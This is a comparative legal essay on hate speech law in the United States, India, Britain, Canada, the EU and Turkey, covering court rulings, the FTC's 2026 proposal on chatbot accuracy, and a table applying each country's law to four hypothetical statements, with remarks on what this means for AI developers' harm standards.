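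The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron disputes the counterspeech remedy in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He imagines a Muslim man walking with his two children in New Jersey who sees a sign urging people not to serve Muslims or let them in. For Waldron, the sign harms the man's dignity, meaning his standing as an equal member of society, and this harm is distinct from offense. People in a decent society rely, usually without noticing, on the assurance that they can shop, work and send their children to school as members in good standing. Each sign weakens that assurance a little and shows other bigots that they are not alone. Counterspeech cannot fully repair the damage because a person who must keep arguing for equal standing has already lost some of it.

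Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, had argued against hate speech laws on grounds of democratic fairness. He held that a majority may legitimately force its opponents to obey laws against discrimination only if those opponents were free to speak against them in whatever terms they chose. Waldron answers that people can oppose an antidiscrimination law without calling anyone vermin, and that a law does not lose all its legitimacy because some opponents had to moderate their language. Dworkin's point is stronger against prosecutions for harsh argument about immigration or religion than against prosecutions for signs like the one in New Jersey. Waldron has not shown that hate speech laws provide the assurance he describes, or that officials would apply them only to clear cases.

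### What a private developer may do

Dworkin was writing about coercion by the state. A company that declines to write the New Jersey sign fines nobody and leaves the user free to write it, so its staff could accept Waldron's account of the harm without rejecting Dworkin's limit on government. The First Amendment likewise binds federal, state and local government but not private companies. OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore apply a harm standard far stricter than any statute Congress could pass, including a list of protected groups, and a user who is refused has no First Amendment claim against the company.

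The Supreme Court went further in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media platforms moderate posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Justice Kagan's majority opinion compared a platform that compiles a feed under its own content rules, including bans on hate speech, to a newspaper editor choosing what to print. On this view, the platform's choices are expression, and a state may not override them to achieve a balance of opinions it prefers.

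*Moody* is weaker authority for developers than it may look. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, and Justice Alito, writing for three justices, called the discussion of feeds non-binding. Justice Barrett raised a doubt that bears more directly on language models. She asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool works out what is hateful. A developer that writes a detailed constitution and trains a model on it has a stronger claim to have made such a choice than one that leaves the definition to the model. Whether a chatbot's own output counts as protected speech is a separate question, as is whether that output is covered by Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

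### Federal pressure on model output

Federal officials have recently pushed developers to adjust their models' output less. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A second order, in December 2025, went beyond government purchases. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, 90 days to publish a statement on state laws that require companies to alter AI output, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

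The FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote. It rests on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency argues that customers reasonably expect accurate answers from chatbots because companies market them as tools for solving problems. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue an ideological aim instead may be deceiving those customers. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's analysis, ordinary errors do not count as deception, and a company's motive is no defence. The agency's example is a model trained to distort factual answers to correct what its developer sees as historical injustices.

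The FTC also argues that obeying a state law is no excuse, because federal law overrides a state statute where the two conflict. Its example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which deals with discriminatory outcomes. In a passage quoted in IAPP's *A View from DC*, the agency predicts that companies may suppress accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'" to avoid liability under the Colorado law.

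Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that training a chatbot to avoid responses that discriminate against specific groups could violate section 5. That seems to describe any harm standard for hateful speech, though the theory fits some cases much better than others. A model that openly refuses to write a racist joke doesn't mislead anyone about a fact. The risk is greater where a model quietly changes an accurate answer, say about crime rates among immigrants, to avoid reflecting badly on them. The FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception if they make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of the user's, according to a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Steptoe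 adds that boilerplate is unlikely to satisfy the agency. A constitution published on a company's website might not be prominent enough.

Opponents say the proposal itself violates the First Amendment. EFF (2026), a digital rights group commenting jointly with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, argued that developers make subjective choices at every stage of building a model, so there is no "unaltered" version the FTC could order them to restore. The groups also warned that vague language would let officials pressure companies informally. The FTC's best answer is that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. That answer works if a company promised neutrality and secretly did something else. But *Moody* bars the government from imposing its own idea of ideological balance on private speech, so the answer is weaker if officials infer the promise from general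 advertising and then decide for themselves which outputs are ideological.

The FTC stopped taking comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 31 July. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final version would be guidance on how the agency reads section 5, and the FTC would have to persuade a court of that reading in an actual case.

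## How does Indian law judge speech that sets communities against each other?

India's constitution protects free speech but, unlike the First Amendment, lists the grounds for limiting it. Article 19(1)(a) gives every citizen the right to freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows "reasonable restrictions" on these grounds: India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation and incitement to an offence. Justice Oka (2025) repeats this list from an earlier ruling in his judgment in *Imran Pratapgadhi versus State of Gujarat*. The list does not include hatred, equality or religious feelings, so governments usually defend laws against hateful speech as protections of public order. In *Ramji Lal Modi* (1957), the Supreme Court accepted that defence for the offence of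 insulting religion, reasoning that deliberate and malicious insults tend to cause disorder.

No Indian statute defines hate speech. The main offences are in the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), the criminal code that replaced the colonial Penal Code of 1860 on 1 July 2024. The BNS kept most of the old wording, so rulings on the old sections still apply.

| BNS section (old number) | What the speaker does | State of mind | Required effect | Maximum sentence |
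|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 (153A) | Promotes, or tries to promote, disharmony, enmity, hatred or ill-will between groups | Intent, which the courts have added | None in the main clause | 3 years |
| 197 (153B) | Claims that a group's members cannot be loyal to the constitution, or should lose their rights as citizens | Not stated | None for these claims | 3 years |
| 299 (295A) | Insults the religion or religious beliefs of a class of citizens | Deliberate and malicious intention to outrage religious feelings | None | 3 years |
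| 302 (298) | Says something in a person's hearing, or makes a gesture in their sight | Deliberate intention to wound that person's religious feelings | None | 1 year |
| 353 (505) | Circulates false information, rumours or alarming news that turns groups against each other | Intent, or mere likelihood | Enmity, hatred or ill-will, intended or likely | 3 years |

A court can impose a fine instead of prison for any of these offences. Under sections 196, 197 and 353, the maximum prison term rises to five years if the speaker commits the offence in a place of worship or at a religious ceremony. Section 353 exempts people who pass on a statement in good faith and reasonably believe it is true.

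Section 299 exists to fill a gap in section 153A. In 1927 the Lahore High Court acquitted the publisher of a pamphlet mocking the Prophet Muhammad, reasoning that section 153A covered enmity between living communities, not attacks on a dead religious leader. The colonial legislature created the new offence within months.

### Caste, language and place of birth

Section 196 lists religion, race, place of birth, residence, language, and caste or community as grounds of hatred. A leaflet urging Mumbai to expel migrants from Bihar could fall under it even if the writer and the migrants share a religion and a race. The list ends with "any other ground whatsoever", but the hatred must still be between religious, racial, language or regional groups, or between castes or communities. In *Javed Ahmad Hajam* (2024), the Supreme Court also read that phrase as covering only "analogous" grounds. The section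 does not mention sex, sexual orientation or disability.

Castes are hereditary social groups that Hindu tradition ranks, though Indians of other religions have them too. Scheduled Castes are government-listed groups that others once treated as "untouchable", and many of their members call themselves Dalits. Scheduled Tribes are indigenous communities that the government lists separately. The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 makes it an offence to insult members of these groups in order to humiliate them, or to abuse them by caste name, "in any place within public view". It also prohibits promoting hatred against them. These offences carry sentences of six months to five years, and only someone outside the listed groups can commit them. An American court would strike down a law that protected only one side of a dispute in this way.

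The public-view condition excludes some serious abuse. In August 2026, Hruthin reported in the newspaper *Kannada Prabha* on a Supreme Court ruling that the Act does not apply to caste slurs spoken in a closed private room. The speaker must also be attacking the person's caste, so an insult during a land dispute is not covered merely because the person insulted is Dalit.

Caste abuse is hard to recognise from vocabulary alone. "Chamar" is the name of a caste associated with leatherwork, and it is used in government records and by members of the caste to describe themselves. In *Swaran Singh* (2008), the Supreme Court held that it is an offence to call a member of a Scheduled Caste by that name in public view in order to insult them. A word filter would either block these neutral uses or miss the insult. An annotator who grew up outside South Asia might not notice that the word can be an insult.

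### What the speaker must intend

The main clause of section 196 does not mention intent, but the Supreme Court has required it for decades. *Balwant Singh v. State of Punjab* (1995) concerned two public employees who shouted slogans near a cinema in Chandigarh in 1984, hours after Sikh bodyguards had assassinated Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. The men called for an independent Sikh state and, in one slogan, for driving Hindus out of Punjab. The court acquitted both of sedition and of promoting enmity. It held that the prosecution had to prove they intended to cause disorder or incite violence, and that a few slogans shouted by two men and ignored by the crowd did not prove this.

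In *Manzar Sayeed Khan* (2007), the Supreme Court quashed a case against the publisher and printer of an American scholar's book about Shivaji, the seventeenth-century Maratha king. Police in Pune had opened the case after some readers took a passage as a slur on Shivaji's parentage. The Court held that judges must infer intent mainly from the language of the work and the circumstances of its publication, and must read the work as a whole. A prosecutor can't rely on one strongly worded passage or connect scattered sentences by elaborate inference.

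Merely discussing conflict between communities is not an offence either. After masked attackers beat non-tribal youths in the north-eastern state of Meghalaya, Patricia Mukhim, a newspaper editor there, asked on Facebook why the authorities did not punish such attacks. A village council complained that she was stirring up trouble between tribal and non-tribal people. In 2021 the Supreme Court quashed that case too, because she was asking for equal protection.

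The *Mukhim* judgment, however, leaves unclear which intention must be proved. In passages that Oka later quoted, it describes this intention first as one "to cause disorder or incite people to violence" and a paragraph later as one to promote enmity or hatred between classes of people. The second version fits the words of the statute better and is easier to prove. Someone who posts that a religious minority are vermin plainly means to promote hatred, but it is harder to tell whether he wants violence, and that question decided the case of the two men in Chandigarh, who went free.

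*Amish Devgan v. Union of India* (2020) contains the Supreme Court's fullest discussion of hate speech. Devgan, a television anchor, had called a revered Sufi saint a plunderer during a debate, and viewers complained to the police in several states. He apologised and said he had meant a medieval sultan. The court refused to quash the cases, but it combined them into one investigation and protected him from arrest while he cooperated. It did not rule on his guilt, because there had been no trial.

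Under *Devgan*, judges consider the content of the speech, the speaker's intent and the harm the words caused or were likely to cause. They also consider who spoke, to whom, where and on what occasion. A popular anchor or a politician must take more care than an ordinary citizen, because audiences give their words more weight. The court also told judges to be slower to punish members of historically oppressed communities who use harsh language to describe their own experience. A Dalit writer's furious attack on the upper castes may therefore be lawful where a minister's attack on Dalits in similar language would not be. A reward model can't make that distinction unless the text identifies the speaker.

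### The strong-minded reader

Indian judges consider how words are likely to affect "reasonable, strong-minded, firm and courageous men", rather than people "who scent danger in every hostile point of view". Justices Bose and Puranik of the Nagpur High Court set this standard in a 1946 judgment about a newspaper article that the colonial government considered dangerous. The Supreme Court adopted it in 1988, when it refused to stop a television serial about the violence surrounding Partition.

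The best recent application of this law concerns an Urdu poem in a video posted by Imran Pratapgadhi, an opposition member of the upper house of parliament. He attended a mass wedding in Jamnagar, Gujarat, in December 2024, and posted a 46-second video of it with the poem in the background. The poem's speaker addresses "those who are blood thirsty" and promises to meet injustice with love, then tells the ruler that if the bodies of "our loved ones" are a threat to the throne, "we" will bury them happily. A complainant said that the words incited one community against another, and the police opened a case under sections 196, 197, 299 and 302, among others.

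The Gujarat High Court refused to stop the investigation. It wrote that the poem "certainly indicates something about the throne", and treated replies to the post as a sign that it would disturb social harmony. It added that a member of parliament should know better than to post such a thing. Oka and a second Supreme Court judge read the poem and disagreed. They found that the poem mentions no religion, caste, language or region, that the throne stands for unjust rulers, and that the speakers promise to suffer violence rather than commit it. The judges also found it impossible to attribute criminal intent to Pratapgadhi, and quashed the case in March 2025.

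Both courts had the same text, in which a nervous reader would notice blood, corpses, an oath and a threatened ruler, see the angry replies underneath, and conclude that trouble was coming, while a steadier reader who followed each sentence to its end would find a poem about non-violence. The choice between these readers also decided *Javed Ahmad Hajam*, in which a college teacher had used his WhatsApp status to call the day India ended Kashmir's special constitutional position a "Black Day". The Bombay High Court thought the message might stir up some people's emotions. The Supreme Court held that a few people's ill-will is not enough, and that the test is the effect on reasonable people in significant numbers.

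The German test uses its imagined reader, the "unprejudiced and sensible public", to settle what a statement means, whereas the Indian test uses its strong-minded reader mainly to settle what the statement is likely to do. The Indian test is better understood as a decision about who should bear the risk than as a prediction, because the people most likely to join a riot are not the reasonable and courageous ones. If the law judged speech by its most excitable audience, any group could silence a critic by threatening to riot. The Bombay High Court made a similar point in 2001, when it reversed the seizure of a play about Gandhi's assassin. In a passage that Oka approved, the court reasoned that the freedom of playwrights and poets would be worth little if it depended on whether the public found their message acceptable.

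The standard is also ambiguous because the 1988 judgment equated the strong-minded reader with the ordinary reasonable person, English law's "man on the top of a Clapham omnibus". Many ordinary people are neither firm nor courageous, especially in a town that has recently had a riot. An annotator told to imagine an average local reader might label a provocative post harmful, while one told to imagine a courageous reader might pass it. Annotators who mark every text that might offend somebody are using the standard that the Supreme Court rejected.

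### Who gets investigated

Before a judge applies these tests, a police officer decides whether to register a first information report (FIR), the document that opens a criminal investigation. The offences in sections 196, 197, 299 and 353(2) are "cognizable", which means the police can investigate and arrest without a court's permission. Under a 2013 ruling, they must register an FIR whenever a complaint discloses such an offence. Oka held that the officer must first read the words to judge whether the complaint does so. The new procedure code also lets officers spend up to 14 days on a preliminary inquiry if the maximum sentence is at least three years but less than seven. Oka said they should normally hold this inquiry in speech cases, to avoid registering FIRs against people who were exercising a constitutional right.

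People under investigation may have to go to the Supreme Court to stay out of jail. *Supreme Court grants anticipatory bail to social worker in hate speech case* (Yadav) describes a man from Chhattisgarh who wrote on Facebook about "breast tax", a levy said to have once applied to women. The complaint alleged that he had distorted history and demeaned Hindu women. The Supreme Court's order protects him from detention but does not end the case.

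Critics say that the police are much slower to act against the powerful. They made this argument to the Supreme Court in 13 petitions, which Justice Nath and a second judge decided on 29 April 2026 in *Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay versus Union of India* (Nath, 2026). One lawyer for the petitioners said that the authorities were reluctant to act against speakers in positions of authority. Another warned of selective enforcement when the victims belonged to minorities. Most of the petitions concerned speech against Muslims, but in two, the petitioners complained that the authorities had failed to investigate speech against Hindus.

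The central government replied that the petitioners should have gone to the police and the lower courts first, which some had not done. The Election Commission argued that existing statutes were adequate and the problem was enforcement. Nath largely agreed with both. He held that judges cannot create offences and that the law contains no gap for them to fill. He wrote that the difficulty appeared to stem from "selective, delayed, or inconsistent application" of procedure. A complainant whom the police turn away can go to the district's police superintendent and then to a magistrate, who can order an investigation. The court refused to supervise the police itself.

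One of the connected appeals tested that remedy. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *2026 Supreme Court Mid Year Review* (2026), it concerned slogans by Anurag Thakur and Parvesh Verma, two politicians of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), shortly before the Delhi riots of 2020. Thakur, then a junior minister, had led a rally in a chant about shooting traitors. The communist politician Brinda Karat and a colleague complained to the police commissioner, a police station, a magistrate and the Delhi High Court, all without success. The magistrate and the High Court said they could not order an investigation without the government's prior permission, or "sanction".

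Nath ruled that this was wrong. A court needs sanction before it takes up a case against the accused, but the police do not need it to investigate. This is a real gain for complainants, because a government can no longer prevent an investigation of its own ministers by withholding permission. Karat still lost. The High Court had also found that the speeches neither targeted a specific community nor incited violence, and the Supreme Court agreed that they disclosed no offence. Its short passage on this point does not quote the speeches, whereas Oka had explained a short poem almost line by line. On 3 August 2026, LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Dismisses Brinda Karat's Review Plea Against Supreme Court's Clean Chit* (2026) reported that the court had rejected her request to reconsider.

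The April judgment also weakened two earlier orders. In October 2022 the Supreme Court had told three police forces to open hate speech cases without waiting for a complaint, whatever the speaker's religion, and in April 2023 it extended the order to every state. Officers who hesitated risked punishment for contempt of court. Nath held that failing to open a case is contempt only if the officer knew about the offence. He closed two contempt petitions, one of which listed 55 speeches, because nobody had complained to the police. He closed two more because the police had since registered FIRs, and four others continued.

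SabrangIndia's *The Supreme Court blinks when it comes to Hate Speech* accuses the court of undoing several years of its own work. The Leaflet's *Is the Supreme Court's 'Existing Law' Argument on Hate Speech Enough?* reports an average of four hate speech events a day in 2025 and argues that the ruling leaves victims stranded between the courts and parliament. Neither that count nor the petitions can show how often the police treat similar speakers differently, because the count measures speeches rather than proven crimes and the petitions were not a representative sample of police decisions. But the court itself accepted that enforcement is uneven, and its remedy relies on victims pursuing the same police who turned them away.

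More policing would not satisfy everyone. In August 2026 Oka, by then retired, said that courts should protect fundamental rights and not decide what citizens may say, according to Hindustan Times' *Courts can't ‘teach or preach’ citizens on what to say* (2026). Both complaints can be right, because the police can investigate some speech too readily, such as a poem, and be too slow to investigate other speech, such as a minister's. A developer that used Indian FIRs as examples of unlawful speech would train its model on both kinds of error.

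### Karnataka's bill

In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed two new offences. One was incitement to hatred on grounds that included sex, gender identity, sexual orientation and disability. Parliament did not enact either offence, and Nath left that decision to legislators.

The southern state of Karnataka tried to enact India's first law specifically against hate speech. Its assembly passed the Karnataka Hate Speech and Hate Crimes (Prevention) Bill on 18 December 2025, and the upper house followed. The text quoted in Bar and Bench's *Karnataka Assembly passes India's first anti hate speech law* defines hate speech as any public expression made out of bias and meant to injure a person, group or community, or to stir up disharmony, enmity, hatred or ill-will against them. NDTV's *Karnataka Governor Reserves Hate Speech Bill For Presidential Assent*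 lists gender, sexual orientation and disability among the grounds, alongside religion, race, caste and place of birth. Section 196 has no minimum sentence, but a first offence under the bill carries one to seven years in prison and a fine of 50,000 rupees, according to The Wire's *Hate speech in Karnataka to attract up to 7 years imprisonment* (2025).

The bill would also punish ill-will towards one person, "alive or dead", while section 196 requires hostility between groups. A hostile biography of a king or a saint would therefore fit the bill's definition more easily, though a prosecutor would still have to prove the intention and the bias. Shobha Karandlaje, a central government minister, called the bill "vague, overbroad, and susceptible to misuse", as The Week's *Shobha Karandlaje urges Governor to withhold assent to Karnataka hate speech bill* (2025) reported. She belongs to the BJP,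 which is in opposition in Karnataka, but free speech activists objected too. South First's *Inside Karnataka's hate speech Bill* (2025) describes their concerns about broad definitions and sweeping powers to order content removed. The state's home minister answered that the bill upholds constitutional ideals by preventing discrimination.

The bill has not become law. Governor Thaawarchand Gehlot reserved it for the President of India, and one of his main objections was that the definition was vague, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka Governor withholds assent on Hate Speech Bill, sends for Presidential assent*. Both parliament and the states can legislate on criminal law, but a state law that conflicts with a national one prevails within the state only if the President has assented to it. The President acts on the central government's advice. PRS Legislative Research's *The Telangana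 Hate Speech and Hate Crimes (Prevention) Bill, 2026* cites news reports that the Home Ministry considers the matter substantially covered by the BNS and other laws. Telangana has nevertheless introduced a similar bill, and Odisha's law commission has recommended one. If the President approved some of these bills and not others, the same post could carry different penalties in neighbouring states, and a single set of rules for India would no longer be accurate.

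## How do the laws treat the same statement?

German, American and Indian law start from different constitutions and use different concepts, so the easiest way to compare them is to apply each to the same few statements. It is also useful to include Britain and Canada in the comparison. British law protects racial groups more strongly than religious ones, and Canadian criminal law punishes the promotion of hatred only in an extreme form. International agreements also set standards, which the five countries follow to very different degrees.

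### Britain: race and religion

Britain's main statute is the Public Order Act 1986. Part III makes it an offence to use "threatening, abusive or insulting" words, or to publish such material, if the speaker intends to stir up racial hatred or the words are likely to do so. Racial hatred means hatred of a group because of its colour, race, nationality, or ethnic or national origins. A speaker who did not intend to stir up hatred is not guilty if he neither meant his words to be threatening, abusive or insulting nor realised that they might be. The maximum sentence is seven years.

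Parliament added religion in 2006, on narrower terms. Under Part 3A of the *Public Order Act 1986*, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up religious hatred. The same conditions apply to hatred based on sexual orientation. Another section of the Act protects "ridicule, insult or abuse" of religions and of their followers' beliefs and practices. So a man who tells a rally that the citizens of some country are vermin may commit an offence, but saying the same of a religion's followers is not an offence under Part 3A unless the words are also threatening.

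The usual justification for protecting race more strongly than religion is that nobody chooses a race, while a religion is a set of ideas that people can argue about and leave. But British courts treat Jews and Sikhs as ethnic groups as well as religious ones, so they get the stronger protection, while Muslims and Christians generally get only the weaker. What follows describes England and Wales, because Scotland replaced the main racial hatred offences with its own statute in April 2024.

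Hamit Coskun's case shows how English courts handle an attack on a religion. Coskun grew up in Turkey and objects to its government's turn towards Islam. In February 2025 he burned a Quran outside the Turkish consulate in London while shouting insults about the religion. A man threatened to kill him, fetched a knife and slashed at him. Prosecutors charged Coskun with religiously aggravated disorderly behaviour. The basic offence, under section 5 of the Public Order Act 1986, carries only a fine, and the Act's protection for ridicule of religion does not apply to it. A magistrates' court convicted him, but Southwark Crown Court acquitted him that October. Its judgment, *Rex v Hamit Coskun* (2025), begins from the principle that English law contains no offence of blasphemy. Howard's *Freedom of expression, blasphemy and religious hatred* explains that Parliament abolished the offence in 2008.

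The prosecution appealed again and lost. In *DPP v Coskun*, Warby and Obi (2026) wrote that conduct is "likely" to cause harassment, alarm or distress only if that is its natural and probable result. What happened afterwards may be relevant but is not decisive, so the knife attack did not make Coskun guilty. They also quoted an earlier ruling that "freedom only to speak inoffensively is not worth having". India's strong-minded reader standard similarly prevents a violent listener from deciding what a speaker may say.

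According to the summary in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Coskun* (2026), the High Court held only that the Crown Court was entitled to acquit on the evidence before it, which is a narrower decision than some headlines might suggest. Coskun had stood on a nearly empty pavement and approached nobody. Someone who burned a Quran in front of worshippers leaving a mosque could well be guilty.

The law may also change. According to *Major policing reforms delayed until Autumn as Labour changes its leader* (2026), Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, gave ministers a review of public order and hate crime law in May 2026, but they had not published it by mid-July. The article is by the Free Speech Union, a campaign group that had pressed for the review's release.

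### Canada: extreme hatred

Section 319 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2026) contains two general offences, each carrying up to two years in prison. The first is inciting hatred in a public place where a breach of the peace is likely to follow. The second is wilfully promoting hatred anywhere except in private conversation, whether or not a breach of the peace is likely. A defendant accused of wilful promotion can argue that the statements were true, or that they concerned a matter of public interest and he reasonably believed them.

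Section 318 of the *Criminal Code* (2019) defines the groups that these offences protect by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, gender identity or expression, sexual orientation, disability and age. It does not list caste or immigrant status.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the offence of wilfully promoting hatred in *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), by four votes to three. James Keegstra, a high school teacher in Alberta, had taught his pupils antisemitic conspiracy theories. The majority accepted that the offence restricts free expression but considered the restriction justified, because hate propaganda damages its targets' dignity and can lead to discrimination and violence. They also read the offence narrowly. According to the Canadian legal magazine LawNow, promoting hatred means more than simple encouragement, and the speaker must either intend the hatred or foresee it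 as substantially certain. In England, a prosecutor in a race case can instead prove that the statement was likely to stir up hatred.

*Saskatchewan Human Rights Commission v. Whatcott* (2013) concerned a civil law under which a tribunal could award compensation without proof of intent. William Whatcott had distributed flyers attacking gay people. The Supreme Court struck out the law's ban on speech that "ridicules" or "belittles" a group and kept only the ban on exposing people to hatred. Judges must ask whether a reasonable person who knew the context would see the words as exposing people to hatred, regardless of whether the words or the ideas behind them are offensive. The Court found that two of the four flyers broke the law. It said that portraying people as animals or subhuman is one of the most extreme ways to vilify them.

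The Parliament of Canada wrote the Court's definition of hatred into the criminal law with *Bill C-9* (2026). The bill defines hatred as an "intense and extreme" emotion clearly associated with "vilification and detestation", and states that a statement does not promote hatred solely because it humiliates, hurts or offends. It also created an offence of wilfully promoting hatred by publicly displaying a swastika, SS bolts, a noose or the symbol of a listed terrorist group. The bill received royal assent on 18 June 2026 and took effect on 18 July.

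The bill also repealed a defence for good-faith opinions on religious subjects. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026) states that the repeal does not criminalise religious teaching. That is right about ordinary sermons, because a preacher who does not wilfully promote hatred never needed the defence. But the repeal removes protection from a preacher who knowingly promotes hatred while sincerely explaining scripture.

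### International standards

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. This is unusual, because most human rights treaties limit what governments may restrict. A state can impose this ban through civil law, so the article does not always require prison. All five countries have joined the treaty, but the United States did so on condition that Article 20 would not oblige it to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. Britain reserved the right not to pass further legislation.

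The European Union goes further for its own members. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires them to make it a crime to publicly incite violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. They must also punish the denial or gross trivialisation of genocide if it is likely to incite violence or hatred. The maximum prison sentence must be at least one to three years. These rules are a minimum, but states may narrow them by punishing only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or is "threatening, abusive or insulting", in a passage the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes. Because two member states can both comply when only one of them punishes a given leaflet, a developer cannot treat the decision as a single European harm standard.

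Neither text explains how serious speech must be before it becomes a crime. The UN human rights office held expert workshops on that question in 2011 and 2012, and the result was OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013). It sets out six factors:

- the social and political context when the person spoke
- the speaker's position and influence over the audience
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of the words, including how direct they are
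- the extent of the speech, meaning its reach, its frequency and the size of its audience
- the likelihood, including imminence, that it will lead to action against the group

The *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page version of the Rabat Plan, presents the plan's six factors as conditions that a statement must meet together before it amounts to a crime, and United Nations guidance for field staff repeats this. Media Defence's *Module 6*, a training text from a legal charity, notes that merely circulating material is not enough to show intent. The plan is advice and does not bind courts. English and German law are both less demanding, since English law convicts some speakers who did not intend hatred and German law presumes that Holocaust denial endangers public peace. The American incitement test is at least as demanding as the plan on likelihood and intent. Annotators can judge only one of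 the six factors, content and form, from the words alone.

### Turkey

Turkey has applied its hate speech law in ways that depart far from the text. Article 216 of the Turkish Penal Code punishes inciting one section of the population to hate another on grounds of social class, race, religion, sect or region. Since 2005 it has also required a clear and imminent danger to public safety. As written, that condition is harder to meet than any in section 130(1) of the German code.

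Turkish authorities have nevertheless used the article and its predecessor, Article 312, against their critics. İbrahim Incal, a member of a pro-Kurdish opposition party, helped prepare a leaflet accusing local officials in İzmir of driving Kurds out of the city. A state security court sentenced him to more than six months in prison for inciting hatred. In *Incal v. Turkey* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that his conviction violated his freedom of expression, because the leaflet, read in context, did not incite violence or hatred. Also in 1998, a court convicted Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then the Islamist mayor of Istanbul, under Article 312 for reciting a poem at a rally, and he later went to prison. In January 2025, during Erdoğan's presidency, police detained the opposition leader Ümit Özdağ the day after he attacked the president in a speech. A court jailed him pending trial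 on accusations of inciting hatred through his posts about refugees.

Özdağ's posts were hostile to refugees, and some democracies might have investigated them too. But the timing suggests his criticism of the president prompted the arrest. A developer that trained a model on Turkish convictions would risk teaching it that criticism of officials is hateful.

### Four statements in five countries

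The following examples are imaginary. All are printed or spoken aloud, because statements published online can also break other laws, such as the English ban on grossly offensive electronic messages.

- **(a) The leaflet.** Someone hands out a leaflet in a shopping street. In a sober, pseudo-scholarly tone, it denies that the Nazis murdered Jews in gas chambers. It contains no insults and demands nothing.
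- **(b) The satire.** A small press sells a comic booklet that portrays the founder of a major religion as a fraud. It does not mention the religion's present-day followers.
- **(c) The speech.** A speaker tells a calm crowd that a group of people are vermin and should leave the country. In one version, the group are immigrants from a particular foreign country, and in the other, they are a low-ranked caste. The speaker does not call for violence.
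- **(d) The worksheet.** A history teacher gives pupils a worksheet that quotes a slogan of the Nazi stormtroopers and asks who used it and why.

| | (a) Leaflet | (b) Satire | (c) Speech | (d) Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | **Offence.** Courts presume that denial endangers public peace | **Doubtful, probably lawful.** Reviling a creed is an offence only if it could disturb public peace | **Offence** against immigrants, as an attack on human dignity. **Doubtful** for a caste with few members in Germany | **Lawful.** Teaching is exempt from the ban on Nazi slogans |
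| United States | **Lawful.** Government may not punish a viewpoint | **Lawful.** Same reason | **Lawful.** No incitement to imminent lawless action | **Lawful.** No relevant ban |
| India | **Doubtful.** No denial offence; depends on intent to promote hatred | **Doubtful.** Depends on "deliberate and malicious" intention to outrage believers | **Probably an offence**, but **doubtful** if the court requires intent to cause disorder | **Lawful.** No intent to promote hatred |
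| England and Wales | **Doubtful.** No denial offence; depends on whether the text is abusive or insulting and likely to stir up hatred | **Lawful.** The Act protects ridicule of religion | **Offence** against immigrants, if hatred is intended or likely. **Doubtful** for a caste | **Lawful.** Not threatening, abusive or insulting |
| Canada | **Probably an offence**, but **doubtful** without proof that the writer wilfully promoted antisemitism | **Lawful.** It attacks a belief, not a protected group | **Offence** against immigrants of one national origin, if wilful. **Doubtful** for a caste | **Lawful.** No wilful promotion of hatred |

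The leaflet example has a real counterpart in the case of Ernst Zündel, a German living in Toronto who published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. A jury convicted him of spreading false news, but in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down that offence as a violation of free expression. Canada later deported him to Germany, where a court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years in 2007 for incitement, including Holocaust denial. Canada moved closer to German law in 2022, when it criminalized wilfully promoting antisemitism by condoning, denying or downplaying the Holocaust. Because the Canadian offence requires wilfulness, a prosecutor still has to prove what the writer wanted or foresaw, while a German court can usually presume the danger.

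Tone matters most in England. In *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld convictions for publishing racially inflammatory material. The case began when a synagogue received a pamphlet mocking the Holocaust. That material was plainly abusive. A dry text with footnotes is harder to call insulting, though a jury might find it insulting to accuse Jews of inventing a genocide.

For the satire, the most important difference is what each law protects. Canada protects people who belong to a religion but allows mockery of the religion itself, while India protects religious belief directly. Even in India, a conviction is uncertain, and much less likely than an investigation, because an author who wants to amuse or persuade may have no malicious intention.

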